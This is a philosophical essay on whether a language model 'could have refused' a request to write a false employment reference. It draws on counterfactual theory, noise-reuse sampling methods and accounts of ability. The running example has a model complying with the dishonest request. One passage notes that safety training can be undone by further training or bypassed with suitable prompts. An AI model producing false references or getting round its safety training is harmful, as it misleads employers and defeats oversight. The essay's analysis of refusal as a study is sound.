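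Whether the chess engine could have castled depends on whether it castles in similar positions. If it uses no random numbers, those positions must differ slightly from the original, for example by having one pawn on a different square. The same test applies to both language models, and writing out the option of refusing doesn't count toward passing it. A model that mentions refusal in every run but never refuses could not have refused, even if it wrote that it could.

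In *Determinism and Inevitability*, the philosopher Helen Steward (2006) argues that examining nearby cases answers the wrong question. She was responding to Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, which uses the same method. People who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the actual situation. If things had to go as they did under the actual conditions, it is little comfort to learn that they could have gone differently under slightly altered ones. Steward thinks Dennett needs to explain why the altered conditions are relevant but fails to do so.

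Dennett has a partial answer, which Steward reports. A steamship travelling at 20 knots may be able to do 25. If we held everything fixed, we would have to deny this, and "can" would mean no more than "does". This is a good reason to look beyond exact replay when we ask what a ship or a program can do. But it doesn't show that the ship could have been doing 25 knots at that moment with its engine set as it was, which is closer to the incompatibilist's question.

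Steward also argues that nearby cases don't give the meaning of "could". Suppose a duck quacked as Austin putted, and he missed. If he holes the putt in every nearby case without the quack, he would have holed it. If he holes it in only some of them, he might have. But someone with no skill at golf might also hole a putt by luck, so "might have" is weaker than the "could have" that Austin meant. Steward takes Austin to mean that he had the ability at the time. Likewise, a refusal in one rerun out of five shows that the model might have refused. That leaves open whether it had the ability to refuse, and whether we can analyse abilities in terms of what would happen if someone tried.

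### Options at the level of agency

List argues that whether a system is deterministic can depend on the level at which we describe it. At a low level, a computer running an AI system carries out binary operations, and its exact state determines what it does next. At a higher level, we describe the system by what it represents and aims at. Each high-level state is compatible with many low-level ones, which may lead to different results. So an action can be possible given the high-level state even when the low-level state rules it out.

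In the example, a high-level description might be that someone has asked the model for a false employment reference and the model tends to be helpful and honest. Many combinations of exact wording and seed fit this description. Some lead to the letter and some to a refusal, so both are possible given the description, even though each combination allows only one reply.

Having several possible futures isn't enough, because nearly anything has them under a vague enough description. List therefore adds that our best explanation of the system must treat it as an agent choosing between options. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter faced several parties, weighed them up and picked one. The explanation wouldn't work without those alternatives. We often ask the same kind of question about machines, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than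 stopping.

List disagrees with McCarthy and denies that the chess engine passes this test. We can describe the engine as choosing the best move, but we can also describe it as a rule that turns each board position into the next. The second description mentions no choices and seems to explain the engine's behaviour just as well, so List sees no need for the first. He notes a possible reply, that we may have to mention the engine's goals to state the rule. If so, the second description still relies on the language of choice.

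The model that answers at once is a harder case. No one can explain its letter by tracing billions of arithmetical operations, and List allows that a system may count as a choosing agent if it is too complex to explain in any other way in practice. But the letter can be explained as an agent's act only if the model also has fairly stable beliefs and goals. List acknowledges the worry that language models give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts, though he thinks they may still have such beliefs and goals. If a model complies on one run of a prompt, refuses on another and asks a question on a third, that gives some support to the worry.

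There is more support for an explanation in terms of choice in the case of the model that writes out its options. Its text contains a reason for refusing and shows that the model went ahead regardless. If the reply regularly changed when that reasoning changed, List would have good grounds for saying that refusing was an option for the model.

A sceptic can answer that the high-level description only leaves things out. After someone shuffles a deck of cards, a player may say that the next card could be any of the 52, but only because the player doesn't know the order of the deck, which already settles the matter. In the same way, "the model could have written the letter or refused" may be true only because the description omits the seed. The objection is especially strong for software because an engineer with access to the seed and the rest of the system can rerun the program and find out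 exactly what it will do, which nobody can do with a voter.

List has a partial answer, because he separates having options from being unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but the choice is still his. On his view, he has options because the best explanation of his order refers to a choice between drinks, and this is true however much his friends know. If having options only meant that other people couldn't predict him, he would have fewer options the better his friends knew him, which seems wrong.

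List's argument works better for people than for language models, because it requires choice to remain the best explanation of what they do. Suppose researchers discovered a short, simple rule that predicted every refusal from a few features of the prompt and the seed. The model would then be in the same position as the chess engine, and by List's test we should stop saying that it had options, although nothing about the model had changed. List can say that it never had any, since he allows that a good explanation may be only evidence of a real capacity for choice, not what the capacity consists in. But then the difficulty of explaining today's models in any other way is weak evidence that they have options, because it may be due only to how little we understand them.

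## Counterfactuals about a different prompt

The user sent prompt A, and the model wrote the letter. Suppose the user had instead sent prompt B, which mentions the landlord. At temperature 0, the model would have refused, because it always refuses prompt B at that setting. At temperature 1, it has only a 0.5 chance of refusing prompt B, so it is less clear that "would" is the right word.

### "Would" and "might" when the reply is random

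In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes a coin that nobody ever tosses. He argues that if the result of a toss would be a matter of chance, it is false that the coin would have landed heads and also false that it would have landed tails. Either claim would be true only if something guaranteed that result, and then the toss would not be a matter of chance. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". By the same reasoning, it is false that the model would have refused prompt B and also false that it would have complied.

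Hájek doesn't think a high chance of an outcome is enough to show that it would happen. Suppose a coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, and someone concludes that it would land heads if tossed. They should say the same about each of 100 million tosses, which commits them to saying that every toss would land heads. The chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by their own standard it would not happen. The same problem arises for a request that a model refuses 99% of the time. We might want to say that the model would have refused each of 1,000 people who never sent the request, but the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is about 0.00004.

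Hájek concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false, because quantum physics seems to leave a little chance in almost everything. Even "if I had jumped, I would have come down" is false on his view, although he thinks people can still reasonably say it. By the same reasoning, the claim that the model would have refused prompt B at temperature zero is false if there was any chance of a stray particle disrupting the computation.

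A blog post with the same title, *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), gives a shorter version of the argument. If prompt B leaves any chance of a reply other than refusal, the model might not have refused. On Lewis's view of "might", this contradicts "it would have refused", so the "would" claim is false. Philosophers dispute Lewis's view, and they have also questioned the step from "there is a chance" to "it might". Schwarz, in *Kocurek on chance and would*, discusses an objection to the step from a chance of tails to the claim that the coin could land tails. The objection is that this step fails when the if-clause says more than that the coin was tossed. If someone had tossed the coin and it had landed heads, there would have been a chance of tails while it was in the air, but in that case it could not have landed tails.

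Samplers normally use pseudo-random numbers, so their draws aren't strictly matters of chance. But "if the user had mentioned the landlord" doesn't specify which seed the sampler would have used or how the user would have phrased the extra sentence. Hájek has a companion argument about this kind of imprecision. If some ways of filling in the details lead to a refusal and others lead to the letter, then the model might not have refused, and the claim that it would have is still false.

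Some philosophers avoid these conclusions by treating counterfactuals as claims about probability. On one version, "the model would have refused" is true if prompt B makes refusal probable enough. This keeps the claim about jumping true, but its supporters have to accept that each of many things would have happened although not all of them would. On another, the sentence is neither true nor false but expresses how likely the speaker thinks a refusal is, supposing that the user sent prompt B. When the chance is 0.5, neither version lets us say outright that the model would have refused, but both let us say that the chance of refusal would have been 0.5 if the user had mentioned the landlord. Hájek can agree with that claim about chance, since he accepts that the circumstances of an imagined toss may determine its chances.

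Lewis looks at all the closest worlds, but Stalnaker supposes that a single world is closest, and the model gives only one reply in it. So on Stalnaker's theory the model would have done exactly one of three things: complied, refused or asked a question. But there may be no fact that settles which. Hájek quotes a story of Stalnaker's in which someone runs off with a coin before Tweedledee and Tweedledum can toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thinks neither of them is right unless some fact makes him right, though Stalnaker can still say that the coin would have landed one way or the other. Hájek thinks they are both simply wrong.

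Other philosophers believe that there is such a fact. They think that even if nobody ever tosses a certain coin, there is an exact number of heads that 1,000 tosses of it would have produced. Stefánsson (2017) defends facts of this kind as a way to save ordinary counterfactuals. He takes them to be primitive, so nothing more basic explains why they hold. On this view, the model either would have refused prompt B or would not have, and the figure of 0.5 measures our uncertainty about which. Hájek argues against this view in *Contra counterfactism* (2020). He finds such facts mysterious, and he thinks that if a fact settled how the coin would land, the toss wouldn't be a matter of chance.

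The counterfactual seems less mysterious for a language model. If we keep the draw the sampler actually made when it produced the letter and change only the prompt, exactly one reply results.

### Whether to keep the draw

People tend to keep the results of random events fixed. For example, if you decline a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, a friend might say that you would have won. Philosophers call this case Morgenbesser's coin, after Sidney Morgenbesser. A natural explanation is that the bet has no effect on how the coin lands. Tweedledee and Tweedledum's coin is different because nobody tossed it, so there is no result to keep fixed.

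The intuition disappears if the bet affects the toss. Suppose a casino tosses one coin for people who bet on heads and another for everyone else. You declined to bet, and the coin for everyone else landed heads. That is no reason to think the other coin would have landed heads too, so your friend can't say that you would have won.

A prompt is like the ordinary bet in that it doesn't affect the number the sampler draws, which comes from the seed, but like the casino's bet in that it affects which reply that number produces. If the random event is the drawing of the number, we should keep the same number when we imagine a different prompt, as we keep the result of Morgenbesser's coin toss when we imagine a different bet. If the random event is the selection of a reply, a new prompt is like a new coin, and we can't infer anything from the old result. Researchers who study counterfactuals for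 language models disagree mainly about which of these is the random event.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard method for keeping the random part of a process fixed. It requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. In the example, the reply is a function of the prompt and the draw, and the draw is the noise. The options lie on a line from 0 to 1 in the order comply, refuse, ask. Pearl's method then has three steps:

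1. Infer the noise from what happened. The model complied with prompt A, so the draw was between 0 and 0.6, and every number in that range is equally likely.
2. Change the input. Replace prompt A with prompt B and leave the noise alone.
3. Recompute the result. For prompt B, compliance runs from 0 to 0.3 and refusal from 0.3 to 0.8, so the model would have refused if the draw was above 0.3. Half of the possible draws were.

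The probability that the model would have refused is therefore 0.5. If we knew the draw, we would know for certain whether it would have refused. A draw of 0.45 would have produced a refusal, and a draw of 0.1 would have produced the letter again.

This 0.5 matches the ordinary chance of refusal on prompt B only by coincidence. Suppose the sampler lists the options in the order comply, ask, refuse. Draws from 0 to 0.6 still produce compliance with prompt A, but draws from 0.5 to 1 now produce refusal of prompt B. Only draws between 0.5 and 0.6 do both, and they make up a sixth of the draws that could have produced the letter. The probability that the model would have refused therefore falls to about 0.17, even though each reply is as likely as before on both prompts. A real sampler of this kind lists tokens in some fixed order, such as their numbers in the vocabulary, which is unrelated to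 whether refusing should be listed next to asking.

### The Gumbel-max rule

Another way to sample avoids putting the options in order. For each token t, the program draws a separate noise value g(t), adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest log p(t) + g(t).

If the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token wins with exactly the probability that the network gave it. An operator could therefore switch to this rule without changing how often any reply occurs. Here is one possible set of noise values, again treating each reply as a single pick.

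| | Noise | Total on prompt A | Total on prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.90 |
| Refuse | 1.0 | −0.61 | 0.31 |
| Ask a question | −0.2 | −1.81 | −1.81 |

With this noise, the model complies with prompt A and would have refused prompt B. If the noise for compliance had been 2.0 instead, compliance would have had the largest total on both prompts.

Chatzi and colleagues chose this rule because it has counterfactual stability. If we change the probabilities after the sampler has picked a token, a different token can replace it only if that token's probability grew by a larger factor, or shrank by a smaller one. Between prompt A and prompt B, the probability of compliance halves, that of a question stays the same, and that of refusal grows by a factor of 2.5. If the model had refused prompt A, stability would require it to refuse prompt B as well, since refusal gained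 the most. But the model complied with prompt A, so any of the three replies to prompt B remains possible.

Their program records the state of the random number generator at each token to recreate the noise later. In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same into the third sentence before diverging. Lyra loses everything she loves, while Maeve gets her lost sailor back. So even with the same noise, a change that ought to be irrelevant can alter the outcome, because it slightly shifts the probabilities.

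They also tested this on two models' replies to 2,000 questions, changing one token in each reply and regenerating what followed. The new text was closer to the original when the program reused the noise. In another test, on Llama 3 8B, reusing the noise also brought the new text closer to the original with a sampler that draws one number per token and lists the tokens in order, but the resemblance was weaker than with Gumbel-max. So reusing the noise explains some of the similarity, and Gumbel-max adds more.

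In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the same rule to study changes to the network itself. They start from a finished text whose noise nobody recorded, draw noise values that would have produced it, and run an edited version of the model with those values. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences that placed it in Paris and generated what the edited model would have written instead. Of the new sentences, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The edit also altered text about other subjects, which its designers wanted to avoid.

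Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of rule needs some defence, because other rules would reproduce the same probabilities. They appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, in which each option has a strength that varies at random and the strongest option is chosen. They show that the noise in such a model must be Gumbel noise to match the softmax probabilities. This is a good reason to choose Gumbel noise if we accept Thurstone's account of choice, but it gives us little reason to apply that account to a language model.

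### Treating the sampler as truly random

Sander Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), argues that there should be no separate noise to keep. He treats the token itself as random, with the probabilities that the network computes. The letter shows how this random process turned out for prompt A, and it carries no information about how the process would have turned out for any other prompt. The answer is then very simple:

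P(the reply would have been y, had the prompt been B) = P(y given prompt B).

This holds whatever the model replied to prompt A. Beckers proves it from the way language models produce text. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the causes of every token in the reply. The sampling results from prompt A therefore don't carry over to prompt B. In the example, the probability of refusal is 0.5, and anyone who can send prompt B to the model repeatedly can estimate it.

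To show what goes wrong with separate noise, he uses a model with two variables, X and Y, which can each be 0 or 1. The probability that Y is 1 is p when X is 1, and q when X is 0, with p smaller than q. We can apply this to the example by letting X stand for the prompt and Y for whether the model refuses, so that p is 0.2 for prompt A and q is 0.5 for prompt B. Each possible noise value then leads to refusal of both prompts, of only one of them, or of neither. At least two ways of dividing up the noise fit the known chances:

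| The noise leads to refusal of | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only prompt A | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only prompt B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neither prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Under both mechanisms, the model refuses prompt A 20% of the time and prompt B 50% of the time. If it has refused prompt A, then under mechanism 1 it would certainly not have refused prompt B, while under mechanism 2 it certainly would have. We cannot find out which mechanism is right by rerunning the model, because each run shows only the result of one draw on one prompt. Statisticians say that the counterfactual probability is not identifiable from the model's behaviour.

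We could instead examine the particular mechanism a real sampler uses, but Beckers objects that this makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. For example, if a sampler takes its seed from the clock and a user sent a prompt on Tuesday, the most likely reply to a different prompt that day could be nothing like the most likely reply to it on Wednesday, even though the day doesn't matter to the question. He adds that computer scientists usually take the meaning of a program that uses random numbers to be the distribution of its results, regardless of how the machine generates the numbers.

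Keeping the actual seed is also a problem if the seed depends on the clock. Typing an extra sentence about a landlord takes a few seconds, so the user would have sent prompt B slightly later and the sampler would have used a different seed. An engineer who had recorded the original seed could run prompt B with it and get one definite reply, but probably not the one the user would have received.

The objection doesn't apply directly to Gumbel-max, because its users stipulate that the noise stays the same, whatever the clock would have done. Beckers separately objects that the method replaces the model's sampler with one that has convenient properties and assumes that the model is still the same. Stability doesn't single out the Gumbel rule either, because many other mechanisms satisfy it and can give very different answers. For anyone who wants stability, Beckers proposes keeping the original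 sampler, ruling out any replies that stability forbids, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the landlord example, this rules out nothing, so the answer is still 0.5.

Beckers's account has an awkward consequence for small changes to the prompt. Suppose the user had added a full stop to prompt A, and this had left all the probabilities unchanged. On his account, there is a 0.6 chance that the model would still have written the letter and a 0.2 chance that it would have refused. With Gumbel-max, it would certainly have written the letter. Many people will prefer the second answer for the same reason that they think you would have won the bet on Morgenbesser's coin. Beckers can reply that if token selection is truly random, even a trivial change of input means a new random event. But people seem to reject this reasoning in the case of the coin.

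If we suppose that the user sent prompt A, as they in fact did, then on Beckers's account the model would have complied with probability 1, because he holds fixed how the process actually turned out for that input. Pearl's steps give the same result, since the same input and the same noise must lead to the same reply. So neither account can make sense of "the model could have refused the same prompt" as a statement about what would have happened with prompt A. It has to be a claim about prior chance, as on the chance reading.

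### The answers compared

The methods give the following probabilities for the reply to prompt B, given that the model complied with prompt A.

| Method | Comply | Refuse | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| One number, ordered comply, refuse, ask | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One number, ordered comply, ask, refuse | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

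The Gumbel-max figure takes some calculation. Picking the largest log p + g is equivalent to a race in which each reply's finishing time is E divided by its probability, where the E values are independent and follow the exponential distribution with mean 1. The reply with the shortest time wins. For the model to comply with prompt A and refuse prompt B, two conditions must hold:

- E(comply) lies between 0.6 and 3 times E(refuse);
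- E(ask) is greater than both 0.4 × E(refuse) and E(comply) / 3.

The probability of this is 33/130, or about 0.254. Dividing by 0.6, the chance of complying with prompt A, gives 0.42.

Other mechanisms can give any probability of refusal between 0.17 and 0.83. Since 60% of draws lead to compliance with prompt A and 50% lead to refusal of prompt B, which adds up to 110%, at least 10% of draws must do both. Dividing 0.1 by 0.6 gives the lower bound of 0.17. The probability is highest when every draw that leads to refusal of prompt B also leads to compliance with prompt A, and dividing 0.5 by 0.6 gives the upper bound of 0.83. The bounds lie on either side of one half, which could matter to a court that asks what would probably have happened.

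The upper bound requires that every draw that led to a refusal of prompt A would lead to something other than a refusal of prompt B, as if mentioning the landlord removed the reason for refusing. Stability excludes this, and requiring it whatever the model replied to prompt A narrows the possible range to between 0.17 and 0.50. The lower end needs only an ordinary mechanism, in which the replies are listed from least to most cautious, so that a higher draw always means a more cautious reply. Mentioning the landlord then turns some letters into questions and all the questions into refusals, but few letters directly into refusals.

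All of these mechanisms fit the model's observed behaviour. With Gumbel-max, for instance, the probability of refusing prompt B is 0.42 if the model complied with prompt A, 1 if it refused and 0.23 if it asked a question. Weighted by how often each reply to prompt A occurs, these probabilities average 0.5, which is the refusal rate that testing prompt B would show.

The Gumbel-max answer also changes if we apply the rule to tokens, as the published methods do. In the version of the example where the letter opens with "Dear" and the other replies open with "I", a model that wrote "Dear" in reply to prompt A would have written "I" in reply to prompt B with a probability of 0.5. The refusal also needs "can't" as its second token, which has a probability of 5/7 after "I" on prompt B. We learn almost nothing about the noise for that choice from the actual letter, because neither "can't" nor "need"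 was likely to follow "Dear". The probability of refusal is therefore about 0.36 instead of 0.42. On Beckers's account it is 0.5 either way.

Beckers's answer seems a good default because it needs no assumption about a mechanism that nobody can observe, and it doesn't depend on how we divide up the reply. Anyone who gives a different figure should say which mechanism they assumed and why it suits the question.

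### What each method is good for

Beckers thinks stability is a poor choice for explaining a reply. To explain why the model wrote the letter, we might look for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different reply. Keeping the noise favours the original reply, which hides such changes. In the example, under Gumbel-max, the model has a 0.5 probability of still complying, compared with an ordinary chance of 0.3 on prompt B, which makes the landlord seem less important. His method also works with commercial models whose samplers outsiders can't inspect. He suggests using it as a baseline to check models' own statements about what they would have said.

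Chatzi and colleagues suggest reusing the noise when a user wants to change a few words of a text and keep the rest as close as possible to the original. They also used it to look for bias. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people with incomes, then changed the sex in each record and regenerated what followed with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. The invented men and women originally had the same median income, so comparing the two groups' medians would have missed the effect.

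Reusing noise can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare models. Beckers mentions follow-up work from the same group, by Benz and colleagues (2025), which uses this method, called coupled token generation, to compare several models. Suppose one model refuses a prompt with a probability of 0.2 and another with a probability of 0.5, and a tester wants to estimate the difference. If each model's noise is drawn separately, the difference between one run of each has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.41. If the models share noise and the second refuses whenever the first does, the difference is 1 in 30% of pairs and 0 in the others. The variance is then 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so the tester needs only about half as many runs for the same precision. This works even if we can't learn anything from shared noise about what either model would really have done.

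### Keeping the meaning instead of the tokens

Many language models now act as agents, choosing actions that software carries out. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that reusing the noise behind individual tokens is a bad way to work out what an agent would have done. In its example, an agent playing a text adventure game sees a bear in the woods and can answer 1 to face the bear, 2 to hide or 3 to run away. It answers "2". Suppose it had instead met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The Gumbel method infers from the first answer that the noise favoured the token "2", so it raises the probability that the agent faces the lion, even though hiding from the bear suggests that the agent is cautious.

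When an agent writes freely instead of choosing from a menu, reusing the noise tends to preserve wording more than meaning. In one case, the researchers altered a model to make its biographies more typical of women's. The token-level method then produced a biography with a different profession from the original, although they had not set out to change the profession.

Their alternative classifies each action by a feature that matters to the user, such as whether it is cautious. The method infers the noise behind the feature and uses it to work out which value the feature would have had in the new situation. It then selects an action, weighting each one by its ordinary probability in the new situation multiplied by the probability that it has the required feature. In the jungle, this favours options 1 and 3, which are both cautious there. The method needs only samples of the model's output,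 so people who can't see inside the model can also use it.

Pona and colleagues tested it on biographies after altering the model as just described, and on Reddit comments after changing the prompt's last token. They measured how often the most likely category, such as a profession or an emotion, differed from the one in the original text. They either chose the categories themselves or had another language model find them.

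| Test | Chosen categories: abstract method | Chosen categories: token-level method | Found categories: abstract method | Found categories: token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% | 41% | 67% |

The abstract method kept the category more often in every test, as its designers intended. This doesn't show that its results are more accurate, because nobody can observe what the model would have written. Sometimes the category ought to change, for example if the new last token turns a friendly comment into an angry one. The models are also small, and the paper gives only illustrative cases for a third set of tests, on games in which an agent can behave unethically. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs many samples, and its results depend on having suitable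 categories.

For the false reference, the obvious feature is whether the model refuses, but we want to know whether that would have changed. Classifying replies by meaning avoids the mistake about the lion, but we still have to assume a mechanism that connects the noise to the feature. The worked example already sorts replies into compliance, refusal and questions, and the probability that the model would have refused still ranges from 0.17 to 0.83.

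## The ability to refuse

A fluent French speaker at dinner with people who know only English is able to ask for the salt in French, but she almost certainly won't. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the darts case to argue that doing something once doesn't show that you have the ability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it in its entry on abilities. So a system that has only a small chance of doing something may or may not have the ability to do it.

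At temperature zero, the model has no chance of refusing prompt A, but it always refuses prompt B, so it seems able to refuse requests for false references. On the ability reading, that ability is enough to make "the model could have refused" true, even for prompt A.

In a weak sense, anyone is able to do whatever they do. If you roll a six with a fair die, you were able to roll a six. The ability reading needs a stronger sense that involves control or at least reliability, and philosophers disagree about what that stronger sense is.

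### If it had tried

G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that someone could have acted otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. Later versions usually replace choosing with trying. According to Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020), this became the default view among philosophers who work on action and free will. The view suits compatibilists because "you would have succeeded if you had tried" can be true even if it was determined that you wouldn't try.

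On this analysis, the model could have refused prompt A if it would have refused had it tried. This condition is suspiciously easy to satisfy, because refusing only requires the skill to write a sentence such as "I can't write this", and almost any language model that started the sentence could finish it.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample shows that someone can meet Moore's condition and still lack the ability. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to take one. A model could be in a similar position if its developers had trained it so heavily to comply that the opening words of a refusal had practically no probability after any prompt. It would produce a perfectly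 good refusal if it started with "I can't", but it would almost never start that way.

Austin's missed putt raises the opposite problem. He tried to hole a short putt and missed, so Moore's condition fails. But Austin insisted that he could have holed it in exactly the same circumstances, and a good golfer presumably has the ability to hole a short putt.

The nearest a model comes to trying to refuse and failing is a reply that begins "I shouldn't write a reference for a job you never held" and then provides the letter anyway. Even if that opening counts as an attempt to refuse, it would be odd to conclude that the model can't refuse if it completes nearly all the refusals it starts.

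A defender of Moore can say that the analysis is only about specific abilities, and that the golfer has a general ability to hole such putts but lacked the specific ability to hole this one. This defense preserves the analysis but contradicts Austin, who said that the golfer could have holed that particular putt.

People who test AI systems tend to agree with the golfer, at least about general ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure may be due to an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or software that misread the answer, so it doesn't show that a capability is missing. By the same reasoning, one letter in reply to prompt A is poor evidence that the model can't refuse. This reasoning doesn't support Austin's stronger claim about the exact conditions.

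### What could count as trying

Moore's analysis assumes that we know what trying is. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin offer a substitute for trying that doesn't require a model to have a will. They count a model as trying to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing it. On their account, a model has a capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the sampler's settings.

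They also suggest a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the user had first told it to output 57 whatever the question was, its answer would be right only by coincidence, and it would still output 57 when 23 was changed to 24.

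For the false reference, the relevant change is to make the job one that the user really held. If the refusal was directed at false references, the model should now write the letter. An irrelevant change would be to ask for "a letter from a former boss" instead of "an employment reference", and the model should still refuse. A model whose system prompt tells it to answer everything with "I can't write this" will refuse prompt A but fail the first part of the test, because it will also refuse the honest request.

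The test needs adjusting for a model that samples its replies. At temperature 1, prompt A can produce a refusal on one run and a letter on the next, so the second part of the test, taken literally, would disqualify every refusal. A tester could instead compare the probability of refusal across prompts. If it stays near 0.2 when only the wording changes and drops to almost zero when the job is real, the refusals depend on the falsehood, even though the model usually complies.

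Harding and Sharadin admit that behaviour can't settle every case, because it may be unclear which rewordings are irrelevant, and two different capabilities might produce the same behaviour. They expect researchers will sometimes have to examine what happens inside the network.

The paper measures a capability by sending a model many requests under several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that aren't attempts, and counting successes among the rest. This makes sense for arithmetic, because a model that answers a sum with a joke hasn't shown that it can't add. It works badly for refusal. If a model writes a requested letter, it hasn't attempted to refuse, so the tester discards the letter. Nearly all the remaining outputs are refusals, so a model that refuses 20% of the time gets almost the same score as one that refuses 90% of the time. The paper recommends also reporting how often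 a model tries when that matters in practice, and for refusal that rate provides nearly all the information.

Harding and Sharadin think that safety training based on people's preferences between replies usually leaves a model able to produce hate speech but makes it much less likely to try. Their evidence is that the training changes the network relatively little, that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that suitable prompts get around it. If they are right, the same training probably adds little to a model's ability to refuse and mainly makes it refuse more often.

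They then imagine a model trained so perfectly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet, as in Lehrer's candy example, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, they borrow a condition from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that the agent have a practically available action by which it would succeed. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it.

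On prompt A at temperature 1, refusing is therefore available to degree 0.2, which is the chance of refusal. The repair handles Lehrer's case by bringing chance back into the definition of ability. Having the ability to refuse still differs from having a chance of refusing, because the chance depends on the prompt the user sent, while the ability requires only that refusal be available under some suitable conditions.

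### Success across situations

Jaster rejects Moore's conditional and defines ability by a success rate. In a simplified version, someone has the ability to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. On this definition, a good golfer who missed a putt still had the ability to hole it, because a good golfer holes most such putts and one miss hardly affects the proportion.

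AI researchers have arrived at something similar. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present in a model M when

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where m is a score, q is a request drawn from some range of requests, p is a way of turning it into a prompt, E stands for the average, and τ is a baseline. The average must be clearly above the baseline and must survive small changes of wording. If the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the average is the chance of refusal over a set of prompts, and testers can estimate it by counting refusals. If half the prompts are like prompt A and half are like prompt B, it is 0.35.

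A model's refusal rate is the share of all runs in which it refuses, while the success rate in Jaster's definition counts only the runs in which it intends to refuse. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the model refuses 350 times, starts to refuse but ends up writing the letter 10 times, and never starts to refuse in the other 640. The refusal rate is 350 out of 1,000, or 35%. If starting to refuse shows an intention to refuse, the success rate is 350 out of 360, or about 97%.

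The right figure depends on whether refusing has to be intentional. Jaster also recognises abilities that involve no intention, such as digesting, smelling, or reading a street sign without meaning to, and her account extends to them. If a model's refusals are more like these, the relevant situations are those that call for a refusal, and the success rate is the same as the refusal rate. This seems the safer way to treat language models, since people can measure how often a model refuses without settling whether it intends anything.

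The result still depends on which situations are relevant and how much weight each gets. If nine in ten requests are like prompt B, the same model's refusal rate is 0.47 instead of 0.35. The requests should also include legitimate ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score even though it can't distinguish a false reference from a true one.

Whether a model is able to refuse also depends on how high a success rate the ability requires. A baseball player who gets a hit in 35% of his official at-bats is one of the best in the game, but a pilot who lands safely 35% of the time isn't able to land a plane. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, one situation in which the model produces the harmful output may be enough to cause concern. The ability to refuse needs a high threshold because refusal is a safeguard against such outputs.

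*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for the probability of success on a reasoning task. Below the lower one, which is tiny, success is effectively impossible, and above the higher one, it is reliable enough to count as a capability. Between them, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Prompt A, with a 0.2 chance of refusal, would probably fall in this middle range, so one refusal would be weak evidence that the model is able to refuse.

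Another of Kenny's examples, also from the encyclopedia, helps explain why. He can always pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but he can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, the model always answers prompt A with a letter, a refusal or a question, but that doesn't mean it can refuse reliably. If the sampler's draw determines which it gives, the model has about as much control over refusing as Kenny has over the colour of the card.

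### Abilities that something blocks

A trained tennis player without a racket, miles from a court, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she isn't in a position to do it. Software can likewise leave a model with the general ability to refuse but not the specific one. For example, an operator might use a model to fill in employment reference forms, with software that sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero at each step. If each field must contain a date or an item from a list, and none of the listed items amounts to declining, the model can't refuse, although the same network would often refuse in an ordinary chat. If one field accepts free text, the model could refuse by writing "I can't confirm this employment" there.

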